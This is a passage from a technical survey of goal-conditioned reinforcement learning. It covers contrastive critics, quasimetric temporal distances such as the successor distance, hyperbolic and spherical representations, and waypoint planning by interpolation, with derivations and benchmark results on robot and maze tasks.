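*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive reinforcement learning to a large robot model whose goals are written instructions. An instruction applies to a whole demonstration, so the method cannot sample it after a random delay. Instead, for a given instruction, the method gives the state and action at step $t$ of a matching demonstration a target weight proportional to $\gamma^{T-t}$, where $T$ is the demonstration's length.

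This weight matches the occupancy measure if the robot reaches the goal at the last step and stays there. It depends only on the number of steps left, so it measures progress within successful demonstrations but contains no direct information about which actions would make the robot fail.

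## Temporal distances and the triangle inequality

In the chain from A to B to C, goals B and C had the same value from A, although B is closer, because value also depends on how long the agent stays at a goal. A temporal distance measures only how hard it is to reach the goal. It can be different from A to B than from B to A, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense.

Suppose a walker takes 10 minutes to climb from a hut to the top of a hill and 4 minutes to walk back down. An ordinary distance, or metric, is never negative, is zero only between a point and itself, and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality,

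$$d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z).$$

Walking times have all of these properties except symmetry, which makes them a quasimetric. They satisfy the triangle inequality because walking via $y$ is one way to get from $x$ to $z$, so the fastest way can't take longer.

### Joining pieces of different trajectories

Suppose half the trajectories in a data set go from S to W and then to U, and the other half go from R to W and then to G. An agent that can choose its direction at W can get from S to G in two steps, but no trajectory in the data takes that route. S and G never form a positive pair, so the optimal contrastive critic treats G as unreachable from S. A distance that satisfies the triangle inequality can't treat G as unreachable, because $d(S,G)$ is at most $d(S,W)+d(W,G)$, and the data contain both parts of the route.

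Joining trajectories in this way is known as stitching. Most methods do it with temporal-difference learning, in which errors can build up along a long route. The alternative is to build the triangle inequality into the network. In 2023, Bo Liu and colleagues proposed the metric residual network, which computes two vectors $u$ and $v$ for each input and combines them as

$$d(x,y)=\|u(x)-u(y)\|+\max_i\,\max\big(0,\;v_i(y)-v_i(x)\big).$$

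The first term is an ordinary distance. The second counts only increases in $v$, so it can differ between the two directions. For the hill, if the vectors $u$ are 4 apart and one coordinate of $v$ rises by 6 from the hut to the top, the distance is $4+6=10$ going up and 4 coming down. The second term satisfies the triangle inequality because the increase from $x$ to $z$ is at most the sum of the increases from $x$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $z$.

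### Why the contrastive critic is not a distance

The critic's score is high for goals that the agent reaches soon and often. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Temporal Distances* that negating this score does not give a temporal distance, because the result is generally not zero from a state to itself.

The chain is an example of this when $\gamma=0.5$ and each of the three states is equally likely to be the starting point. The negative of the optimal score is $\log p(g)-\log p(g\mid s)$, where $p(g\mid s)$ is the discounted occupancy of $g$ from $s$. Here $p(g)$ is 1/6 for A, 1/4 for B and 7/12 for C.

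| From | To | Minus the critic's score | After subtracting the goal's "distance" to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | −1.10 | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | 0.69 |
| A | C | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| B | B | −0.69 | 0 |
| B | C | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| C | C | −0.54 | 0 |

The distances in the third column violate every condition for a quasimetric. Some are negative, the distance between A and B is 0 although they are different states, and the distance from A to C is 0.85 although the distances via B total only 0.15. Subtracting the goal's distance to itself, as in the last column, fixes all three violations.

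### The successor distance

The subtraction cancels $p(g)$ and leaves $\log p(g\mid g)-\log p(g\mid s)$. An agent with a choice of policies can use the best one, so Myers and colleagues define the successor distance as

$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g)=\min_\pi\,\log\frac{p^\pi(g\mid g)}{p^\pi(g\mid s)}.$$

In the chain, the distance is $\log(0.5/0.25)=\log2$ from A to B, $\log(1/0.5)=\log2$ from B to C, and $\log(1/0.25)=2\log2$ from A to C. Each distance is the number of steps times $\log(1/\gamma)$.

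To see why, let $H$ be the number of steps until the agent first reaches $g$. Before then, the agent spends no time at $g$. Afterwards, its future is the same as if it had started at $g$, but discounted by $\gamma^H$. Therefore

$$p^\pi(g\mid s)=\mathbb E\big[\gamma^H\big]\,p^\pi(g\mid g),\qquad d_{\text{SD}}(s,g)=\min_\pi\,-\log\mathbb E\big[\gamma^H\big],$$

with $\gamma^H=0$ if the agent never arrives. The time it spends at the goal cancels, which is why B is now closer to A than C is.

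The distance also increases when arrival is uncertain. If a step from A led to B only half the time, and the agent could not try again, the distance from A to B would increase by $\log 2$. That equals one extra step at $\gamma=0.5$ and 69 extra steps at $\gamma=0.99$.

The proof of the triangle inequality rests on a lemma about waypoints. In terms of arrival times, it is

$$\max_\pi\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{H(s,g)}\big]\;\ge\;\max_\pi\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{H(s,w)}\big]\cdot\max_\pi\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{H(w,g)}\big].$$

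The agent can follow the best policy for reaching $w$, then switch to the best policy for reaching $g$. What happens after $w$ does not depend on how the agent got there, so the expected discount for the trip through $w$ is the product on the right. If the agent reaches $g$ before $w$, it arrives earlier, which can only raise the left side. The switching policy requires memory of whether the agent has visited $w$, but for any single goal there is a memoryless policy that does at least as well. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the triangle inequality.

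The proof holds in random environments, but it requires discrete states. The distance can also be infinite, as it is from C back to A, although the usual definition of a quasimetric requires finite distances.

### Choosing actions by distance

Lemma 3.2 of the 2024 paper relates the distance to the choice of actions, but as printed it appears to contain two errors. The printed conclusion is that the action with the largest distance to the goal has the highest value. In the earlier example, the value of reaching C from A was 0.25 for the step to B and 0.2 for the shortcut. Because the agent stays at C, the corresponding distances are $\log(1/0.25)=1.39$ and $\log(1/0.2)=1.61$. The better action has the smaller distance, so the agent should minimise the distance. The proof in the paper's appendix also uses the minimum.

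The printed equation also lacks a logarithm. It equates minus the distance with the value divided by $p(g)$, plus a term that depends on the goal. The difference between the two actions would then be $0.05/p(C)$, which depends on how common C is in the data, but the distances actually differ by $\log(0.25/0.2)=0.22$ however common C is. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, give the correct relation for the best policy,

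$$d_{\text{SD}}\big((s,a),g\big)=\log V_g(g)-\log Q_g(s,a),$$

where $V_g(g)$ is the value of starting at the goal. This term is the same for every action, so minimising the distance maximises the value.

### Learning the distance from trajectories

To learn the distance, Myers and colleagues write the critic as $f(s,a,g)=c(g)-d\big((s,a),g\big)$, where $d$ is a metric residual network and $c$ is an ordinary network that sees only the goal. They train it with the symmetrised InfoNCE loss. The optimal critic is the negative successor distance plus $\log p(g\mid g)-\log p(g)$ and a constant. These extra terms depend only on the goal, so $c$ can represent them, and they discard $c$ after training. In a second version, they first train a standard inner-product critic, then subtract each goal's distance to itself and fit a quasimetric network to the result.

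The stitching experiment used a two-dimensional navigation task with four types of trajectories, and some routes required combining parts of several types. The method reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. It was also trained on fixed data from a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two data sets per maze.

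| Maze | Successor distance, one step | Successor distance, two steps | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90.3 | 93.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| Medium | 80.5 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| Large | 71.3 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 51.4 |

The one-step version improved on contrastive learning most in the large maze, where stitching should matter most. But quasimetric RL, an earlier method that also builds in the triangle inequality, did no better than plain contrastive learning there, so the inequality alone doesn't explain the gain. All the networks in this comparison were small, and the advantage may not carry over to agents that collect their own data. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the one-step method did poorly in mazes when Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their very deep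 networks.

The learned distance can also differ from the defined one, because the definition takes the minimum over all policies, while the contrastive loss learns distances under the policy that collected the data. In the example with S, W and G, half the trajectories turn towards U at W. With $\gamma=0.5$ and an agent that stays at G, the learned distance from W to G is $2\log2$, although G is one step away. The triangle inequality then makes the distance from S to G at most $3\log2$, which is better than infinity but more than the true $2\log2$.

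### Shortest paths and random outcomes

Quasimetric RL, which Tongzhou Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns shortest paths directly. It pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping the two states of each recorded transition at most one step apart. The triangle inequality then stops the distance between any two states from exceeding the length of the shortest chain of recorded transitions between them. The recorded trajectories can be poor, as long as together they contain the transitions of a good route.

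This works if each action has a single outcome. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a teleporter to show how it fails otherwise. An agent in state $s$ has only one action, which leads to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A but 10 steps from B. With $\gamma=0.99$, the true distance from $s$ to the goal is equivalent to 6.4 steps. A method that treats every recorded transition as one the agent can choose finds a distance of 2, because the data contain a transition from $s$ to A, and collecting more data does not remove this error.

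The triangle inequality does not cause this error. The agent gets from $s$ to A only half of the time, so the true distance between them is equivalent to 70 steps at this $\gamma$. The route via A therefore gives an upper bound of 71 steps, which is valid but useless. Chowdhury and colleagues still combine routes for long distances, but for single steps they average the value over the outcomes that occur. They report the highest average success rate among the methods they compared on 19 tasks from OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching benchmarks.

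Temporal metric distillation, the method in the 2025 paper by Myers and colleagues, also averages over outcomes and aims for the distance under the best policy. It starts from the contrastive distance and adds two requirements to the triangle inequality. The first is that choosing an action costs nothing:

$$d\big(s,(s,a)\big)=0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

By the triangle inequality, $d(s,g)$ is then at most $d\big((s,a),g\big)$ for every action, including the best one. The second requirement is that distances from one step to the next are consistent,

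$$e^{-d((s,a),g)}=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the example with S, W and G, the second requirement gives a distance of $\log2$ from W to G for the action that leads to G. The first requirement makes this an upper limit for W itself, whatever the agents in the data chose there. Applying both again at S gives $2\log2$, the correct distance.

Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly enforcing these requirements leads to the optimal successor distance, provided that the data include every action in every state. They start from distances that are too long and show that the updates shorten them to the optimal distance. The usual proof for value learning does not apply, because the combined update does not always bring two different distances closer together. In practice, the network satisfies the triangle inequality by construction, and two extra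 losses push it towards the other requirements, so the guarantee holds only as far as training succeeds. They report improvements on tasks that need stitching, where contrastive methods struggle, and on noisy, high-dimensional tasks, where quasimetric methods struggle.

### Symmetric distances and distances as descriptions

Seohong Park, Tobias Kreiman and Sergey Levine's Hilbert representations (2024) use a simpler space, in which the straight-line distance between the embeddings of two states approximates the number of steps between them. This distance is symmetric, so it must be the same for climbing a hill as for descending it.

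Straight-line distances are restricted by more than symmetry. If three equal corridors meet at a junction, no straight-line distance can match the route distances among the junction and the three far ends, for the same reason as with the three towns and their road junction.

It is unclear how much using a symmetric distance hurts performance in practice. In *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a one-way term to a symmetric distance and compared the result with a symmetric method, their own adaptation of Hilbert representations. Over six OGBench tasks with images, the directed method averaged 45.9% success and the symmetric one 44.3%. Imitating the recorded actions, which uses no distance, averaged 44.8%. Most of the individual results varied by several percentage points between evaluation runs, so these averages don't show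 that any of the three is better. The directed method's largest advantage over the symmetric one was on moving two cubes (54.7% against 43.3%), but it did worse in a simple maze (11.3% against 22.7%).

The directed distance did reflect time on an object-pushing task, where its rank correlation with the number of steps between two states in held-out trajectories was 0.845. However, the method fits the shorter times in the data more closely than the longer ones, whether the short times came from good choices or good luck. It would therefore tend to underestimate distances in a random environment, as in the teleporter example.

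A goal can also be represented by its temporal distances from all states, as Park, Mann and Levine (2025) do in *Dual Goal Representations*. Measured in steps, goal C in the chain becomes the list $(2,1,0)$, and goal B becomes $(1,0,\infty)$. They prove that an agent can reach a goal optimally when the goal is given only as this list. They also prove that two observations of the same underlying state, such as two photographs with different background noise, get the same list. The second theorem assumes that each observation comes from only one underlying state.

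With many states the list is too long to store, so Park and colleagues approximate the distances, or a transformed version of them, with an inner product $\psi(s)^\top\varphi(g)$ and use $\varphi(g)$ to describe the goal. They report that this improved performance across 20 OGBench tasks. The inner product can represent one-way distances, but it doesn't enforce the triangle inequality. It also doesn't determine the distances between goal vectors, so those distances have no fixed meaning, as with Eysenbach and colleagues' critic.

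| Method | Random outcomes | Direction | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL (2023) | Assumes none | Can differ | Must contain the transitions of a good route |
| Hilbert representations (2024) | Assumes none | Always the same | Must contain the transitions of a good route |
| Successor distance, as learned in 2024 | Allowed | Can differ | Determine whose behaviour the distance describes |
| Temporal metric distillation (2025) | Allowed | Can differ | Must include every action in every state for the guarantee |
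| Dual goal representations (2025) | Allowed | Can differ | Theorems assume that the optimal distances are known |

### Are mazes shaped like trees?

A space can also suit an environment because of its curvature. In hyperbolic space, the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius instead of in proportion to it. The number of branches in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space can represent a tree's distances with almost no distortion. Over short distances, hyperbolic space is nearly flat.

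In October 2026, Klein and colleagues replaced the straight-line distance in a contrastive critic with hyperbolic distance. They first used Gromov's $\delta$ to check whether mazes resemble trees. Four points can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. $\delta$ is half the difference between the two largest sums, which is zero in a tree. For the four ends of an H-shaped road with a crossbar of length 2 and arms of length 1, the sums are 4, 8 and 8, so $\delta=0$. For the corners of an open square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so $\delta=0.41$.

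Klein and colleagues applied the measure to a U-shaped maze for a four-legged robot and divided the result by the size of the region. As the region grew, distances along the route became more tree-like, while straight-line distances became less so. This supports their choice of space, but it does not show that flat space is inadequate, because a corridor without branches is trivially a tree and its route distances fit on a straight line. They acknowledge that networks with flat embeddings can learn this maze, but argue that such networks need more layers to unroll it.

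To test whether the critics had learned the route, the researchers compared pairs of goals at similar straight-line distances but with route lengths that differed by at least 10 units. A critic that measured only straight-line distance would order about half of these pairs correctly. The hyperbolic critics ordered more pairs correctly than the flat critics, which also tended to direct the robot into the wall between it and the goal.

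In a U-shaped maze, a simulated humanoid with 64-layer hyperbolic networks spent about 240 of 1,000 steps at the goal. With Wang and colleagues' 1,024-layer networks, it spent about 100 steps there, and those networks took 12 times as long to train. This comparison somewhat overstates the hyperbolic networks' advantage, because Wang and colleagues report an average of 159 steps for 64 layers on the same task in their main results. With fixed data, the hyperbolic agent had a higher average success rate on all eight OGBench tasks, though the difference was clear on only six.

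The best curvature depended on the environment. In two mazes, making the space almost flat removed the advantage. In an open arena, where the shortest route is a straight line, the humanoid did better the flatter the space was. Hyperbolic critics also had the advantage on a ball-pushing task in an open arena, which does not fit this pattern. Klein and colleagues suggest that moving around the ball requires curved paths.

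Hyperbolic distance is symmetric, so it cannot represent one-way transitions, a limitation the paper notes. Another limitation is that the critic measures the distance between $\phi(s,a)$ and $\psi(g)$, so a waypoint has one embedding as a state and another as a goal. The triangle inequality therefore guarantees only that the direct distance from start to goal is at most the distance via the waypoint plus the gap between the waypoint's two embeddings. Temporal metric distillation has a loss that closes this gap, but InfoNCE does not require it to be small.

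### Training the distance on time

*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) keeps the space flat and trains distances in it to match travel times. If an agent took $\tau$ steps to reach a goal in a recorded trajectory, the target for the distance between the two embeddings is $\tau\log(1/\gamma)$. This equals the successor distance when the agent always needs $\tau$ steps. A second loss pushes apart pairs with no recorded travel time, such as goals from other trajectories, until they are at least 1,000 steps apart on this scale.

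In a difficult maze, the learned distance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the robot needed. Without the first of the two losses, the learned distances were unrelated to the number of steps remaining, and without the second, they tracked straight-line distance.

Yet a policy that simply minimised this distance did not learn. One reason is that the travel-time loss uses only successful attempts. Its target is one step for the shortcut and two for going via B, so it favours the shortcut even though the shortcut fails 60% of the time. The successor distance avoids this mistake because failed attempts lower the expected discount.

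The other reason is that the distance does not measure what happens after arrival. For the successor distance, this did not affect the choice of action, because the time spent at the goal cancelled out. But that cancellation requires the goal to be a complete state, and in these experiments it was only a position, which a humanoid can reach either standing or falling. ChronoSRL therefore uses the embeddings to predict both when the agent will arrive and how long it will stay nearby, and trains the policy on these predictions. Without the second prediction, the humanoid often fell after arriving and spent about 40% less time at the goal.

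With at least eight layers, the full method typically matched in 30 million steps what the best competing method reached in 100 million. Only part of this improvement is due to the geometry. Adding the two distance losses to an existing method more than doubled the area under its learning curve, a measure of learning speed, in one maze, but Bohlinger and Peters attribute most of their overall gain to the predictions and the use of action sequences.

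The correlation of 0.93 came from eight-layer networks with flat embeddings, so flat space was not the main obstacle in that maze. What the loss trains the distance to represent may matter more. However, the main experiments on ChronoSRL and on hyperbolic critics do not compare the two methods. Travel times are also informative only if the agent makes progress. When a robot arm had to move an object that rarely moved during training, ChronoSRL failed, while contrastive critics learned the task.

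## Straight lines in representation space as plans

On a long route, an agent benefits from having intermediate targets, or waypoints, as well as a distance to the goal. If the embeddings of waypoints lay on the straight line between the embeddings of the start and the goal, the agent could find waypoints without search. In *Inference via Interpolation*, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that contrastive learning on time series produces such an arrangement under three assumptions.

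Planning here means inferring the states that an agent probably passed through, given where it started and ended, rather than finding the best route. If the agents in the data usually took a detour, the inferred states lie on that detour.

### The three premises

The encoder $\psi$ maps each state to a vector of $k$ numbers. A learned matrix $A$ turns the embedding of the present state into a prediction for a future one, so the two directions of time can have different scores. The critic is $-\tfrac12\|A\psi(x_0)-\psi(x)\|^2$, and training uses the symmetrised InfoNCE loss with an upper limit $c$ on the average squared length of the embeddings, divided by $k$. The premises are:

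- Gaussian embeddings: over all the data, $\psi(x)$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $c$ in every direction.
- An exact critic: $e^{-\frac12\|A\psi(x_0)-\psi(x)\|^2}=\dfrac{p(x\mid x_0)}{C\,p(x)}$, where $p(x\mid x_0)$ is the distribution of future states and $C$ is the same constant for every pair.
- Markov dynamics: once we know the waypoint, the starting state gives no further information about the final state.

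The entropy argument about uniformity gives some support to the Gaussian premise, and the derivation of the optimal critic supports the premise that the critic is exact, but both describe ideal training.

### From the premises to a waypoint

Write $\psi_0$ for the embedding of the starting state. By the exact-critic premise, the probability of a future embedding $\psi'$ is its overall probability times the exponentiated score:

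$$p(\psi'\mid\psi_0)\;\propto\;e^{-\|\psi'\|^2/2c}\;e^{-\frac12\|A\psi_0-\psi'\|^2}.$$

Both factors are Gaussian in $\psi'$, and so is their product. Completing the square gives

$$\psi'\mid\psi_0\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(\tfrac{c}{c+1}A\psi_0,\;\tfrac{c}{c+1}I\right).$$

The predicted mean is $A\psi_0$ moved part of the way towards the origin, where embeddings are most common.

Now let $\psi_+$ be the embedding of the final state and $\psi_w$ that of a waypoint. By the Markov premise, the probability of the waypoint is proportional to $p(\psi_w\mid\psi_0)\,p(\psi_+\mid\psi_w)$. This is again a product of Gaussians, with

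$$\Sigma^{-1}=\tfrac{c}{c+1}A^\top A+\tfrac{c+1}{c}I,\qquad \mu=\Sigma\,(A\psi_0+A^\top\psi_+),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of $\psi_w$.

If $A=I$, the mean simplifies to

$$\mu=\frac{c(c+1)}{c^2+(c+1)^2}\,(\psi_0+\psi_+).$$

As $c$ grows, the fraction approaches 1/2 and the waypoint approaches the midpoint. With $c=1$, the fraction is 0.4 and the waypoint is 0.8 times the midpoint. For a start at $(2,0)$ and a goal at $(0,2)$, the midpoint is $(1,1)$ and the waypoint is $(0.8,0.8)$. With $c=0.01$, the fraction is about 0.01, and the waypoint is close to the origin whatever the start and goal are.

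A waypoint can also join two trajectories. In the earlier stitching example, no trajectory contains both S and G, but $p(W\mid S)$ and $p(G\mid W)$ are both positive, so their product is positive and W is a possible waypoint between S and G.

If $A$ is a rotation and $c$ is very large, the waypoint is the average of the forward prediction from the start, $A\psi_0$, and the backward prediction from the goal, $A^\top\psi_+$. The joint distribution of $n$ waypoints is still Gaussian, and finding their means requires inverting one matrix. When $A=I$ and $c$ is very large, the means are evenly spaced along the straight line from $\psi_0$ to $\psi_+$.

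For a rotation, the paper gives the mean of waypoint $i$ as $(1-\lambda)A\psi_0+\lambda A^\top\psi_+$, with $\lambda=i/(n+1)$. This applies each rotation once, however far the waypoint is from the start or the goal. Solving the paper's own equations gives a different result,

$$\mu_i=(1-\lambda)A^i\psi_0+\lambda\,(A^\top)^{\,n+1-i}\psi_+,$$

which agrees with the printed formula when there is only one waypoint.

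### Can the premises hold together?

Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether an expressive enough encoder can always satisfy their assumptions. The check below, which is not in their paper, shows that the Gaussian premise conflicts with the exact-critic premise.

The probabilities of all future states must add up to 1 for every starting state. The average of $e^{-\frac12\|A\psi_0-\psi\|^2}$ over all embeddings $\psi$ must therefore equal $1/C$, whatever $\psi_0$ is. But if $\psi$ is Gaussian, this average is

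$$(1+c)^{-k/2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|A\psi_0\|^2}{2(1+c)}\right),$$

which depends on the length of $A\psi_0$. In one dimension with $A=1$ and $c=1$, it is 0.71 for a start at 0 and 0.26 for a start at 2. No constant $C$ fits both.

If $A$ is a rotation, the logarithm of the expression above has a standard deviation of $\frac{c}{c+1}\sqrt{k/2}$, which grows with the dimension $k$ even though the lengths of Gaussian vectors vary little relative to their average in high dimensions. At $c=1$, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 with 16 dimensions to 2.8 with 64. The average gap in score between related and unrelated pairs grows faster, from 10 to 40. The exact-critic premise is therefore a better approximation in high dimensions only relative to the score differences the critic has to represent.

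Adding a suitable function of the starting state to the score removes this mismatch. It does not affect the prediction formula, which compares future states for one fixed start. But a further condition remains, because pooling the predictions from all starting states has to give back the original Gaussian distribution. This requires

$$AA^\top=\tfrac{c+1}{c}\,I,$$

so $A$ must be a rotation (possibly with a reflection) times $\sqrt{(c+1)/c}$. It can equal $I$ only in the limit of very large $c$. If we use the correct scale and no rotation, the waypoint at $c=1$ is 0.94 times the midpoint instead of 0.8. It still lies on the line through the origin and the midpoint, so the main conclusion survives.

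The Gaussian latent variables in the LeJEPA theorem satisfy the corrected premises exactly. If partners are a fixed time apart and have correlation $\rho$, we only need to rescale the latent variables so that $c=\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho=0.9$, the waypoint is 0.994 times the midpoint.

The premises are compatible if the embeddings are uniform on the unit sphere and the score is $u^\top Rv/\tau$, where $R$ is a rotation. The normaliser is the average of $e^{u^\top Rv/\tau}$ over all $v$. This average is the same for every $u$, because $R^\top u$ has length 1 and rotating the sphere leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. Pooling the predictions also gives back the uniform distribution. However, alignment can still pull a trained encoder away from uniformity.

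### Spirals, mazes and robot hands

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested their formulas on points that spiral outwards from the origin. Two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral can be close in the plane but far apart in time. The inferred distributions followed the spirals and gave low probability to points that were close only in the plane.

They then used the formulas in a two-dimensional maze with a simple controller that steers straight towards its target. On its own, the controller reached nearby goals but only 18% of the most difficult ones. Following a series of inferred waypoints raised this to 84%. Waypoints from principal component analysis, a linear method, gave no such improvement, and neither did waypoints from VIP, an earlier method that learns temporal distances. An embedding can therefore encode travel time without having useful waypoints on its straight lines.

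The largest tests used recordings of people operating a simulated robot hand. Each observation had 39 numbers when the hand opened a door and 46 when it used a hammer. The method used linear interpolation to infer five waypoints from the first and last observations of a recording. On 500 held-out door recordings, it had lower errors than VIP, principal components and interpolation between the raw observations. Results on the hammer task were similar.

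To turn a predicted embedding into an observation, the researchers looked up the stored observation with the nearest embedding. Every plan therefore consists of real observations, even if the formula puts a waypoint where no state's embedding lies. This makes the method more practical, but it also means the tests are not very sensitive to errors such as scaling the midpoint by 0.8 instead of 0.94.

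### C-Slerp

*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea on a sphere to simulated robots that collect their own data. Its method, Contrastive Planning via Spherical Linear Interpolation (C-Slerp), scores a state $s$ and a goal $g$ by $\psi(s)^\top R\,\psi(g)$, where all embeddings have length 1 and $R$ is a learned rotation. The vector $R^\top\psi(s)$ is then the predicted direction of a future embedding. A separate critic scores actions, as in standard contrastive reinforcement learning.

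Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, moves along the shortest arc between two points of a sphere at constant speed. For $K$ waypoints, the mean direction of waypoint $i$ is

$$\mu_i=(R^\top)^i\,\mathrm{slerp}\!\left(\psi(s),\,R^{K+1}\psi(g),\,\tfrac{i}{K+1}\right).$$

The planner rotates the goal back by $K+1$ predictions, divides the arc from the start to the rotated goal into $K+1$ equal parts, and rotates the $i$th dividing point forward by $i$ predictions. This is the spherical counterpart of the formula for several Gaussian waypoints derived above. It is an approximation that treats the waypoints as independent and close to their mean directions. The planner adds random variation to the waypoints, which helps exploration.

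The rotation also helps choose how many waypoints to use. The planner computes

$$\ell_K=\psi(s)^\top R^{K+1}\psi(g),$$

which is largest when $K+1$ predictions in a row lead from the start to the goal. It then selects $K$ with probability proportional to $e^{\ell_K/0.1}$. Suppose the embeddings lie on a circle, each prediction turns them by 30 degrees, and the goal is 90 degrees ahead. Three predictions reach the goal exactly, so two waypoints fit best. If at most three are allowed, the planner picks two with probability 65%, and one or three with probability 17% each.

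The formula simplifies by treating predictions of every length as equally precise. In Park and colleagues' derivation, the expected future embedding shrinks by the same factor with each prediction, so longer predictions are less certain.

Every 10 steps, the agent replans and pursues the furthest waypoint that its action critic scores as reachable. If no waypoint scores high enough, it pursues the nearest one.

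### Towers of eight cubes

Park and colleagues compared C-Slerp with five other methods on six movement tasks and six building tasks, without rewards or demonstrations. C-Slerp had the highest success rate on most of them. In the hardest building task, a tower of eight cubes, the agent applied forces directly to the cubes, and established exploration methods did not find one successful state in a billion steps. With a simulated gripper, the tallest tower was five cubes, and only C-Slerp succeeded on all the gripper tasks.

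On short tasks, such as a two-cube tower, standard contrastive learning did about as well. Raising its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 or 0.999, to lengthen its planning horizon, did not close the gap on long tasks.

The ablations tested which parts of the method mattered:

- With a fixed number of waypoints, agents made little progress on the eight-cube tower and did worse in a large maze. Using more waypoints did not consistently help.
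- When agents always pursued the same waypoint in the plan, such as the first, they did worse than with the adaptive choice. The best fixed choice differed between the two tasks.
- With $R=I$, agents did not learn the tested tasks. With a random fixed rotation they learned, but their performance was unstable.
- On the eight-cube tower, only embeddings with at least 256 dimensions led to any success.

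Park and colleagues attribute the failure at $R=I$ to the symmetric score, which cannot distinguish the two directions of time. But setting $R=I$ also makes $\ell_K$ the same for every $K$, so the planner picks the number of waypoints at random. The ablation cannot separate these two explanations. No ablation replaces spherical interpolation with another way of placing the waypoints, so the results are stronger evidence for adaptive planning than for the interpolation formula.

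### Planning with recovered latent variables

Interpolation between contrastive embeddings follows the routes in the data. An encoder that recovers the latent variables up to a rotation supports planning for a different reason, namely that it preserves distances and angles. Theorem 4 of *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* states what this implies for costs. Let $z_t$ be the latent variables at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action that leads to them. A plan of $T$ actions has expected cost

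$$\mathbb E\left[\ell_T(z_T)+\sum_{t=1}^T\ell(z_{t-1},a_t)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of a step and $\ell_T$ the cost of the final state. If the encoder outputs $Qz$ for a rotation $Q$, and no rotation of $z$ changes the costs, then the best plan and its expected cost are the same in the learned space as in the true one. The reason is that every sequence of actions has the same expected cost in both spaces.

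The requirement on the costs is strict, because a cost that no rotation changes can depend on $z$ only through its length. Suppose the latent variables are a ball's horizontal and vertical positions, and the cost increases with horizontal distance from the centre. If the encoder rotated the latent variables by 90 degrees, the planner would penalize vertical distance instead.

The distance to a fixed goal vector also changes under a rotation $Q$. Planning towards a goal works if the same encoder embeds the goal, since $\|Qz-Qz^*\|=\|z-z^*\|$. The theorem also assumes that the effect of each action is known, which a planner in practice would have to learn.

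The paper tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints, using 30 pairs of start and goal positions. For each pair, it interpolated between the two embeddings and looked up the nearest stored images. With an encoder trained on Gaussian pairs, the cost of the resulting paths was statistically indistinguishable from that of straight lines in the space of joint angles. An encoder trained on a policy's trajectories gave paths with a higher cost. Straight lines were ideal here because there were no obstacles. With an obstacle, a straight line could pass through it even if the encoder recovered the joint angles perfectly.

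### Giving the policy a direction

All points on a straight line lie in the same direction from its start, so an agent could follow the line without computing a waypoint. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy this direction. Contrastive agents usually receive the goal as raw coordinates, which in a maze may point through a wall. Here the policy receives the full state together with

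$$d=\frac{\psi(g)-\psi(s)}{\|\psi(g)-\psi(s)\|},\qquad r=\|\psi(g)-\psi(s)\|,$$

where $\psi$ is the critic's goal encoder and, for the current state, takes only the coordinates that define a goal.

Early in training, the embedding of a distant goal is unreliable, so the agent collects data by pursuing states it has already visited. Every 25 steps, it draws 32 candidates from a pool of 512 and picks the one whose embedding has the largest inner product with the goal's. After training, it pursues the final goal directly. A variant also pursues the final goal while collecting data. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the nine tasks, averaged over five runs.

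| Task | Raw goal | Direction, with waypoints | Direction, final goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 18.3 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Four-legged robot, moving a block aside | 45.6 | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| Four-legged robot, moving a ball | 22.6 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 4.4 | 55.4 | 74.2 |
| Robot arm, hard pushing, distant targets | 12.5 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

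The largest gains were on pushing tasks and came from the direction rather than the waypoints. Network size does not explain these gains, since a raw-goal policy with as many parameters succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts at the easy pushing task. Waypoints helped when agents rarely reached the goal early on, as in the humanoid's maze, but lowered performance on the task with the ball. Many of the averages are uncertain. The humanoid's 8.4%, for example, has a 95% margin of error of 9.6 points.

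Swaminathan and colleagues tested whether policies used the direction by changing it after training and keeping everything else fixed. A wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze succeeded 45.8% of the time with the learned direction and 0.2% with the reversed one. In a puck-pushing task, reversing the direction lowered success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still often touched the puck. The policies therefore depended on this input, but these results don't establish that its geometry was useful, because a policy trained on raw coordinates would also fail if given the wrong coordinates.

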